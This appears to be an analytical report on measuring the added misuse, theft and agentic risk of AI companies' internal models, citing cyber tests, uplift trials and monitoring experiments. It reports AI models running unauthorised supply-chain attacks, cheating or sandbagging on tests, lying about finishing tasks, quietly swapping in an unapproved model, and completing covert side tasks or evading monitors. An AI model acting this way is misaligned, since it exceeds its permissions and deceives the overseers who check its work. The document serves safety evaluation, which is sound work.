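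In September 2026 AISI published results from a different kind of test, which measured how often models carried out attacks that the evaluators had not authorised. The models worked in a simulation, with instructions about which systems were in scope. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

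The difference of 22.9 percentage points between Astra and Sol is only a rough estimate of what Astra added to the public baseline. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models, and a competitor's public model might have had a higher rate than Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block Astra's cyberattacks, but the published account doesn't mention this being done for the older models. The percentages also combine how often a model attempted an attack with how often the attack succeeded, so they don't measure skill alone. AISI also cautioned that a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated.

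The choice of baseline made an even larger difference in a test that AISI published on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

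AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards about two weeks before AISI published the results.

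For an analyst assessing GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release, GPT-6 Astra was a better baseline than the older Sol, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is the same as GPT-6 Astra's but differs from Sol's by 100 percentage points.

The two Astra models did differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and about 60% cheaper, which could matter a good deal to an attacker who has little money or has to finish before being noticed.

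A setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. This weakens any claim about how well a model could break in from outside, but it affects comparisons between models less, provided they all had the same initial access.

### What distorts the scores

The software around a model can change its score by more than a new generation of models does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the interactive puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to it during a long task. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others.

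If a company tested an internal model with customised software and took the public model's score from a standard ranking, it could report a gap of 37 points between two identical models. But the customised software may also be a real advantage that the company's staff have over the public. The analyst can separate the effect of the model from that of the software by comparing the models first with the same software, and then with the best software available to each model's users.

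When both models score close to the maximum on a test, the test is saturated and hides any remaining difference between them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, where a model has already trained on test material, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set and used far fewer tokens. Contamination can also exaggerate a gap, because a newer internal model is more likely than an older public one to have trained on a published test.

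Some models may deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an internal model could score 70 on a dangerous task but scores only 55, while the public model scores 50. The measured difference is 5 points, but the real difference is 20. Refusals can also make the measured difference too small, even if the internal model isn't hiding its ability.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing results from different methods and checking whether low scores come from refusals or sandbagging. For the deeper tests, it also suggests using model versions with fewer refusals and extra training in the relevant skill. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its 24-hour review before Mythos Preview was widely used inside the company. No such check can prove that a model performed as well as it could, so a low score is weaker evidence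 of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested.

High scores can also mislead if a model cheats, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026). Counting successful cheating as a success for one model but a failure for the other can shift the measured difference by several points. Evaluators should apply the same rule to both models and report how many runs it affected.

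Small samples are a problem even when everything else is fair. Take Mythos Preview's 3 finished attempts out of 10 on The Last Ones, and assume 0 out of 10 for Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and 3 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the chance that all three successes would come from the same model is

p = 2 × C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 2 × 120 / 1140 ≈ 0.21

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in five. With twice as many attempts and the same success rates, 6 of 20 against 0 of 20, the chance falls to about 0.02. The average number of steps, 22 against 16, uses more of the information in each run and gives further reason to think that the gap is real. But some steps are harder than others, and a lead of six steps doesn't translate directly into damage.

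A result that could be chance is not evidence that two models are equal. By one standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in finishing rates runs from about −4 to 60 percentage points. A company that claimed on this evidence that its internal model added nothing significant would benefit from having run so few tests. For a safety claim, the upper end of the interval matters most, because the test did not rule out a difference that large.

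The Zero Energy result is much clearer. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were equally good, the chance of a split this complete would be about 0.003, even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts. More runs on the same network reduce the uncertainty about that task, but they can't show how a model would do on other networks. The first version of Mythos Preview, for example, finished The Last Ones several times but never finished Cooling Tower. Only testing on a wider range of tasks can reduce the uncertainty about a whole field.

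Published scores can also change even when the model is the same. AISI's April report put Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level exercises at 73%, but the later comparison with GPT-5.5 put it at 68.6%. That change is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models, so their ranking on those exercises is weak evidence of which is more capable.

### Converting lead time into capability

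Outsiders often know only when a company started using a model. They can turn a lead in time into a rough lead in capability if they know how fast models are improving. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If time horizons grow exponentially, then

ratio of time horizons = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

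If the time horizon doubles every four months, an internal model with a 42-day lead has a time horizon 1.3 times as long as the public model's, and one with a six-month lead has a time horizon 2.8 times as long. If the public model could handle ten-hour tasks, the internal one could handle tasks of about 13 or 28 hours. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time, for which AISI gives several estimates.

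| Estimate | Doubling time | 42-day lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI, with Mythos Preview included | 4 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |

A similar calculation is possible with the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates recent progress at about 15 points a year. At that rate, the index rises about 1.7 points in 42 days and about 7.5 in six months. The index doesn't show which abilities account for those points.

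Analysts should measure the lead from the day the company starts using the model until the day the public can use an equally capable one. For Mythos Preview, the 42 days ended with an announcement and a release to partners, so they may understate the lead. Analysts can usually measure the full lead only once a public model has caught up.

For misuse, the lead over open-weight models may be the relevant one. In AISI's evaluations during 2025, open-weight models trailed the strongest models by 6 to 10 months. If time horizons doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, the strongest models would have had time horizons 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as those of open-weight models. AISI later measured a smaller lag, but cautioned that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

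Those jumps are the main reason not to rely on the conversion. A trend averages over many models, and the single model a company deploys may be far above it. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its doubling-time trends for cyber tasks, and it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's network, but an analyst who knew only that Anthropic had used it for 42 days would have estimated a modest improvement of about 30%.

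An index that covers many fields can hide such a jump. Suppose an index averages scores in ten fields, and an internal model gains 40 points in cyberattacks and nothing elsewhere. The index rises by only 4 points. It would rise by the same amount if the model gained 4 points in every field, although the gain concentrated in cyberattacks could be much more dangerous. Time horizons have a similar weakness, since a model's horizon for software engineering may differ from its horizon for virology or for breaking into networks.

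Time horizons also become unreliable when the tasks are too easy for the model. To estimate a time horizon, evaluators fit a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that length accurately. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which gives little indication of how far above 16 hours the true value is.

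AISI's cyber tasks show how this happens. The longest takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over time. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time under the same limit, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. If success rates are this high for both the internal model and the public baseline, the ratio of their time horizons is meaningless, and the company needs longer tasks or another measure, such as the time and money each model uses.

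## Measuring what the model adds for people who misuse or steal it

An internal model's better test score matters for misuse only if the model helps someone do harm that they could not have done with a public model. How much it helps depends on who that person is. Delaney and colleagues are concerned with insiders, employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse an internal model, steal it or maliciously alter it. Insiders' motives range from personal grievances to espionage. An insider may also work with an intelligence service or a criminal group that supplies skills and money the insider lacks.

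Stealing the weights is different from using the model, because a thief runs a private copy that the company can't monitor or switch off.

Outsiders can also get access to a model without stealing its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by one of the guide's co-authors, describes a reported breach in April 2026. An unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

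The main way to measure what a model adds for people who misuse or steal it is an uplift trial, an experiment in which some participants have the model and others don't. These trials can't measure everything an insider might do. For example, an insider could use their position in the company to plant hidden behaviour in its next model, and no public model offers a comparable opportunity.

### What a helpful-only version changes

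An insider with a helpful-only version has no refusals to get past. This insider's advantage over an attacker with only public models therefore comes from both the internal model's greater ability and its missing safeguards.

In the earlier invented example, a person's chance of completing a dangerous task was 17 percentage points higher with the internal helpful-only model than with the best open-weight model. Only 5 of those points come from the internal model being more capable than any public one. The other 12 exist because the public can't use the strongest product without its safeguards.

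The split matters because each part has a different remedy. A company can reduce the larger part by giving the helpful-only version to fewer people and leaving everyone else with a version that refuses harmful requests. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. They also ask whether the ordinary internal version reliably refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. If staff can easily get around its refusals, restricting the helpful-only version achieves much less.

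A helpful-only version of a model may still refuse or underperform on some tasks, which would make the measured uplift too low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the helpful-only version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

### How an uplift trial works

Trials differ in detail, but a good one goes roughly like this:

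1. The researchers choose a safe task that resembles a difficult part of an attack, and define success.
2. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices or trained scientists. They also register their planned analysis, so that they can't pick the most convenient result afterwards.
3. They assign participants to groups at random. Every group gets the same time, instructions and internet access, and only the AI model differs.
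4. The participants work on the task while the researchers block other AI tools.
5. Graders score the results without knowing who was in which group.
6. The researchers subtract one group's result from another's and calculate how large the difference could plausibly be.

A trial that measures what an internal model adds needs three groups: one with the internal model, one with the strongest public model, and one without AI. The difference in performance between the first two groups is the uplift used to estimate marginal risk. The group without AI shows how much of the task people can do on their own, and comparing it with the other two shows how much AI as a whole changes that.

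Most trials leave out the middle group, the people who use a public model. Suppose that 30% of people succeed with the internal model and 5% succeed with only the internet, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If 28% would have succeeded with a public model, the internal model adds 2 points, but if only 7% would have, it adds 23. A trial without the middle group gives the same result in both cases. It can support a claim that the internal model adds little only if the whole uplift over the internet group is small, since a public model is unlikely to be worse than no AI at all.

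Taking the missing number from another trial is risky because the participants, the time allowed and the grading may all differ. Using a public product with filters as the baseline could also overstate what the internal model adds, because novices struggling with the filters might do worse than a determined attacker would.

### The Mythos Preview virology trial

One published trial had all three groups. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure with a virus. They had up to 16 hours of working time. Six used only the internet, ten used Opus 4.6, and twelve used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

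| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview, helpful-only | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working without a human | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group and averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.6 group. Because Opus 4.6 was already public, the second comparison directly measures what the internal model added over a public one, at least on paper.

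The measured difference of 2.3 critical failures is imprecise. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. With a standard deviation of 3, it would run from about −0.4 to 5.0, which includes zero, so the two models could be equally helpful. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 1.0 more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. The schedule may explain some of this, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in its 16 hours and the later groups had three. If a change in schedule or chance can shift the average by 1.0, a difference of 2.3 isn't overwhelming evidence that one model is more helpful.

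The system card also labels only Mythos Preview as helpful-only. If the Opus 4.6 group used a version that refused some requests, part of the difference came from safeguards. That would be a realistic comparison between an insider and a member of the public, but it wouldn't isolate the gain in capability. The trial had no group using another company's model or an open-weight one.

The effect of 2.3 fewer failures on risk is even harder to judge. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, as did the best from the Opus 4.6 group. A single critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, so none would have worked as written. The better model might greatly help an expert who could find and fix four mistakes but not six, but it would not yet help a novice who could fix none. Anthropic adds that a significant gap remains between writing even a perfect protocol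 and carrying it out.

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. This threshold is for absolute ability, so a model could improve a lot on the public baseline without reaching it. In this trial, Mythos Preview resulted in about a third fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6, but the average was still well above the threshold.

### Trials in later system cards

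Later human exercises were more elaborate but less useful for comparing models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, and asked them to plan a catastrophic attack. In a separate trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but does not describe any group that used a public model. Results from even ten people using Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold, would have given some indication of what Mythos 5 added.

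Another exercise in the same system card paired six biologists with language-model experts to solve a benign problem in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. Anthropic called this its strongest sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. In a similar exercise for a later model, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but such reversals are to be expected with two or three teams on each side.

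Both exercises compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had the same model. The results suggest that AI narrows the gap between them, but don't show how much an older public model would have narrowed it. The 72.5 days is a grader's estimate of how long the work would take without AI, and nobody attempted the task that way.

The Mythos 5.1 card also says that Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Omitting a trial is sensible if the new model resembles an earlier one, but it makes a good middle group more important in the trials Anthropic does run, because later assessments may depend on those results for some time.

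### A trial of novices in a real laboratory

Written protocols don't test whether someone can do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had equipment and materials but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

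The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, an article about forecasts of the trial, adds that some of the relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Refusals therefore probably explain little of the result.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift, but it isn't good evidence against it either. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

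The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed 21 of them with AI than without it. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

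Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest practical help. The trial estimates how much the public models of the time had changed what novices could do. It doesn't measure what any internal model added, because it had no middle group and anyone could already use ordinary versions of the models. A similar trial today would need new models in both AI groups.

The result also applies poorly to employees of an AI company. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. Many said YouTube was more helpful than any single model. An AI developer's staff would probably get much more from a model, although most would be no better at laboratory work than the participants. The teams in Anthropic's later trial, which included an experienced user of language models, more closely resemble an insider working with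 outside accomplices.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. He considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money. He also notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models appeared while this trial was under way.

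Timing is just as much a problem for an internal model. The laboratory work alone took 58 days, while Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each new model can be trusted. He accepts this delay only where a company can tighten its safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Internal use can meet the first condition because the company can restrict access at any time, but it can't take back stolen weights.

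### How many people a trial needs

The trial by Hong and colleagues was large for the field but still too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

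The usual rough formula for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

| True success rates | People needed in each group |
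|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | about 30 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 6.6% and 8.7% | about 2,500 |

The first two rows assume that 5% of people succeed with the internet, 20% with a public model and 30% with the internal one. Showing that the internal model beats the internet would then take about 30 people per group, while showing that it beats the public model would take 290. Three groups of 290 would be 870 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The last row multiplies their internet group's success rate by 1.32, their pooled estimate for the three core tasks. Detecting that difference would take a laboratory trial with 5,000 novices, which no one is likely to run.

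Righetti points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is a good argument for always including a public model. But splitting the same participants among three groups leaves fewer in each, which makes every comparison less precise.

A company also needs a large trial to show that its model adds little. Suppose the true success rate is 10% with both models, and the company wants to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. It needs about 570 people in each group for an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval falls below 5 points. With 50 people in each group, the interval would typically extend about 12 points on either side of the measured difference.

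Researchers can learn more from fewer participants by measuring partial progress instead of only final success. Anthropic's count of critical failures and the 22 steps in the laboratory trial are both measures of partial progress. But partial progress may not lead to harm. Someone who gets from step 5 to step 15 of a 22-step procedure has still produced nothing dangerous. Partial measures are therefore good for detecting that an internal model helps more than a public one, but they give poor estimates of how many more attacks would succeed.

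### Cheaper substitutes

Few companies will run a full trial for every internal model. Delaney and colleagues think that one is needed only after a significant advance in capability, and that a report can rely on recent results that are still valid. Between trials, companies use quicker methods, but each leaves out something that matters for the comparison.

**Expert grading.** Anthropic asks specialists to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate its uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2. For Mythos 5.1, two models later in the same line, the median among biology experts was again 2. This coarse scale can miss a real difference between an internal model and a public one. The experts can also disagree widely. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist,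 and a third gave it 0.

Experts also differ from most potential attackers, so their ratings may overstate what a novice would gain. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its mistakes, while others carried its mistakes into their plans. It would help if the same experts tried both the internal model and a public one without being told which was which. The Mythos Preview testing allowed a limited comparison between models because some of the experts had also tested Opus 4.6. Two of them gave the same scenario a higher feasibility score with Mythos Preview.

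Asking experts to predict a trial's result is even cheaper, but less reliable. In the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 points. The AI group's completion rate was in fact 1.4 points lower than the internet group's.

**Knowledge tests** are quick, and a company can repeat them for every version of a model. On a virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, while human experts averaged 0.221. Righetti notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Novices in the laboratory trial could use o3, but they still weren't significantly more likely to finish. Knowledge tests don't measure whether a user knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer or has the manual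 skill for laboratory work.

Small differences on such tests can also be meaningless. On Anthropic's virology test, Opus 5 initially scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test's software, Mythos 5 was ahead, by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic didn't regard either difference as important, and a company that reported either as the gap between an internal and a public model would be reporting noise.

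**Simulated tasks.** An AI agent can attempt a long task without a human participant. In the Mythos Preview trial, five runs of the model without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, surprisingly close to the 4.3 averaged by people using the model. Running a public model the same way would have been a cheap extra comparison. The method works best where the attack happens on a computer, as with the simulated networks used to compare cyber skills. For biology, it leaves out laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials. Automatic grading can also go wrong. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology simulations because the grader may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

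These methods are most persuasive when they all show that an internal model is no better than a public one and the company has looked hard for refusals and sandbagging. A clear gain can justify restricting the model or running a proper trial, even though it doesn't establish how much more harm a person could do. For internal use, restricting the model is often easier than running a trial. For example, a company can decide that its sales staff don't need a helpful-only model without testing it on 870 participants.

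### Theft of the model's weights

A stolen model adds to risk in proportion to two things: how likely the theft is, and how much more harm the thief can do with the stolen model than with what was already available. In the simplest case,

added risk from theft = chance of theft × (chance of catastrophe with the stolen model − chance with the best alternative)

For someone who misuses or steals the model, the alternative is usually an open-weight model. But a thief who can break into the company may also be able to take the weights of its public product, which complicates the comparison.

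Delaney and colleagues mostly set outside thieves aside for this reason. They argue that stealing an internal model's weights is probably no easier than stealing a public product's, and possibly harder. This is plausible, since a company needs to run a popular product on many more machines. But their argument covers only the chance of theft, and the stronger model is worth more to a thief even if both are equally hard to steal.

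Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing a company's model weights. Suppose also that the chance a catastrophe follows is 1% if the thief has only an open-weight model, 3% with the company's public model and 5% with its internal model. (These numbers are invented and much too high for most thieves.) If the company has only the public model, theft adds 2% × 2 points, or 0.04 percentage points of yearly risk. If it also has the internal model and the thief takes that instead, theft adds 2% × 4 points, or 0.08, which is twice as much even though the chance of theft is the same.

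The chance of theft may also change. Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets as the gap between them and public models widens. If more attempts raised the chance of theft from 2% to 3%, the total in the example would be 0.12 points, three times the original figure.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public model should have stronger protection by default, an approach it calls differential security. The essay places the leading companies at roughly the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, which should stop criminal groups and some insiders. The proposal would require the riskier internal models to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable cyber organisations, such as those of major states.

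The example supports the basic idea. When the internal model doubles what a thief gains, from 2 points to 4, the company has to halve the chance of theft, from 2% to 1%, to keep the risk the same. It is uncertain how much more security that would take, and the essay acknowledges that strict controls make work harder for staff. Protecting a few internal models first would at least limit the disruption and let the company test measures before applying them everywhere.

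To apply the rule, a company has to know which internal models it has. The essay recommends an inventory that includes helpful-only versions, models trained to misbehave for research, and versions specialised for dangerous fields. Some of these never get a full set of evaluations because the company doesn't intend to release them. A small research team's copy could then be more dangerous than the flagship model and have weaker protection.

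Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, which makes it hard to base security on whether a model is public. A thief who stole the weights behind Fable 5, the public product, would have the capabilities of Mythos 5 without the filters. Giving extra protection only to the internal copy would achieve nothing if the same weights sat on less secure servers for customers. The added risk from theft depends on how much more the weights can do without safeguards than the models people can already download.

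Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It added that it did not think such states were prioritising this, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. That comparison is about how likely access is, so if Mythos 5 can do more than those models, an equal chance of access still means greater expected harm.

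The added harm also depends on when the theft happens. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears six months after the theft, the thief has had a six-month advantage, and stealing the same weights after that adds little. Security can therefore prevent the most harm when a model is new and furthest ahead of anything public. At that stage, the company also knows least about what the model can do, and researchers are making the most experimental copies of it.

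## Measuring the risk from the model's own actions inside the company

An AI agent that edits a company's training code can do damage that a customer's chatbot cannot, even if both run on the same model. Most of the danger from a model's own actions inside the company comes from privileged access that outside users do not have. An analyst who compares an internal agent with a public model as customers use it will therefore count almost everything the agent could do as added risk, whether or not the internal model is more dangerous than the public one.

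To find out what the newer model adds, the analyst has to keep the job fixed and compare it with the strongest public model doing the same internal work with the same permissions. In the earlier invented example, an internal research agent posed a yearly risk of 0.15 percentage points through its own actions, and the best public model would have posed 0.10 points in the same role. Each figure is the product of two factors:

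risk from the model's own actions = chance of a serious harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose both models have a 1% chance each year of making a serious attempt, and that the internal model would succeed 15% of the time and the public one 10%. Their annual risks are then 0.15 and 0.10 percentage points. But if the internal model is better aligned and has only a 0.6% chance of making an attempt, its risk falls to 0.09 points. Using it would then make the company slightly safer even though it is more capable, so a capability test alone can't show whether the added risk is positive.

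The public model in this comparison will usually be the company's own, because few developers would let a competitor's hosted model work on their code and security controls.

Companies also tend to give more capable models wider permissions. Suppose the public model posed 0.06 points of risk under the company's old permissions and would pose 0.10 under the new, wider ones, while the new model poses 0.15 under the wider ones. Upgrading the model and widening permissions together then adds 0.09 points, 0.04 from the permissions and 0.05 from the model. If the company would never have given the weaker model the wider permissions, all 0.09 points result from having the new model, and a report that gives only the 0.05 omits nearly half of the added risk.

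### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take. Motive is whether it might attempt them, and a habit of cheating on difficult tasks counts even if the agent has no human-like desires. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

A company can compare an internal model's ability to cause harm covertly with a public model's by giving both the same tests. Each test in SHADE-Arena instructs the model to complete a legitimate task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious. According to *Covert Capabilities*, a digest of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts and Opus 4.6, the public model, in 0–3%, a difference of 1 to 5 percentage points. At a 5% success rate, a model would fail about 19 times for each success, and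 many of the failures could alert someone.

A poor score for the internal model can be informative even without testing the public one. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that also covers AI risk, describes a test by a METR researcher working inside Anthropic. The researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Since a public model is unlikely to do much worse than chance, the internal models can't have had much of a lead in this skill. But with only 32 strategies, a model that sorted exactly half correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

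Motive is harder to compare, because the rate of bad behaviour depends heavily on how difficult the task is. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task that METR had made difficult, while companies report much lower rates for everyday work. In another METR test, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, so it found a free model online and used that instead. An agent inside an AI company may also run short of computing power, and it could reach far more of it than the agent in this test could.

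These examples involve a public model, so the baseline already includes a good deal of motive. To show that an internal model is worse, a company would have to find that it oversteps its instructions more often than the public model on the same tasks. Misbehavior doesn't always rise or fall steadily with capability. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor and 10% for the model before that. A company should also compare the models on the tasks it assigns them. Fewer tasks are impossible for a stronger model, which gives it less reason to cheat, but staff may then give it harder ones.

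AISI's test of unauthorised supply-chain attacks measured means and motive together. Such a test can show that one model is more dangerous than another in the same role, but not whether better alignment or tighter limits on its tools would reduce the danger more.

When both models have identical permissions, some controls limit them equally. According to 80,000 Hours, for instance, two people have to approve access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. But monitoring may work less well on a stronger model, which would give it more opportunity to cause harm. In an experiment that METR (2026) describes in its February progress report, one model carried out tasks while another reviewed its actions for signs of a hidden second task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had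 tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. Anthropic took this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

A company can test this by having the internal model and the strongest public model each carry out planted harmful actions, and measuring how many its monitors catch. The internal model could increase risk as an agent but also reduce it, because the company can use it to monitor its agents. Without it, the company would have only public models for both jobs. A fair test therefore compares the results with the internal model as both agent and monitor to the results with public models in both roles.

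### METR's exercise at four companies

METR used this scheme to study agents inside four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each which non-public facts it could disclose. It published the public report in May, and the companies had no right to approve it.

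According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR gathered evidence by running six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents from public system cards and companies' private accounts, and studied what behaviour the companies' training rewarded. It gave little weight to standard tests of a model's tendency to misbehave and to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

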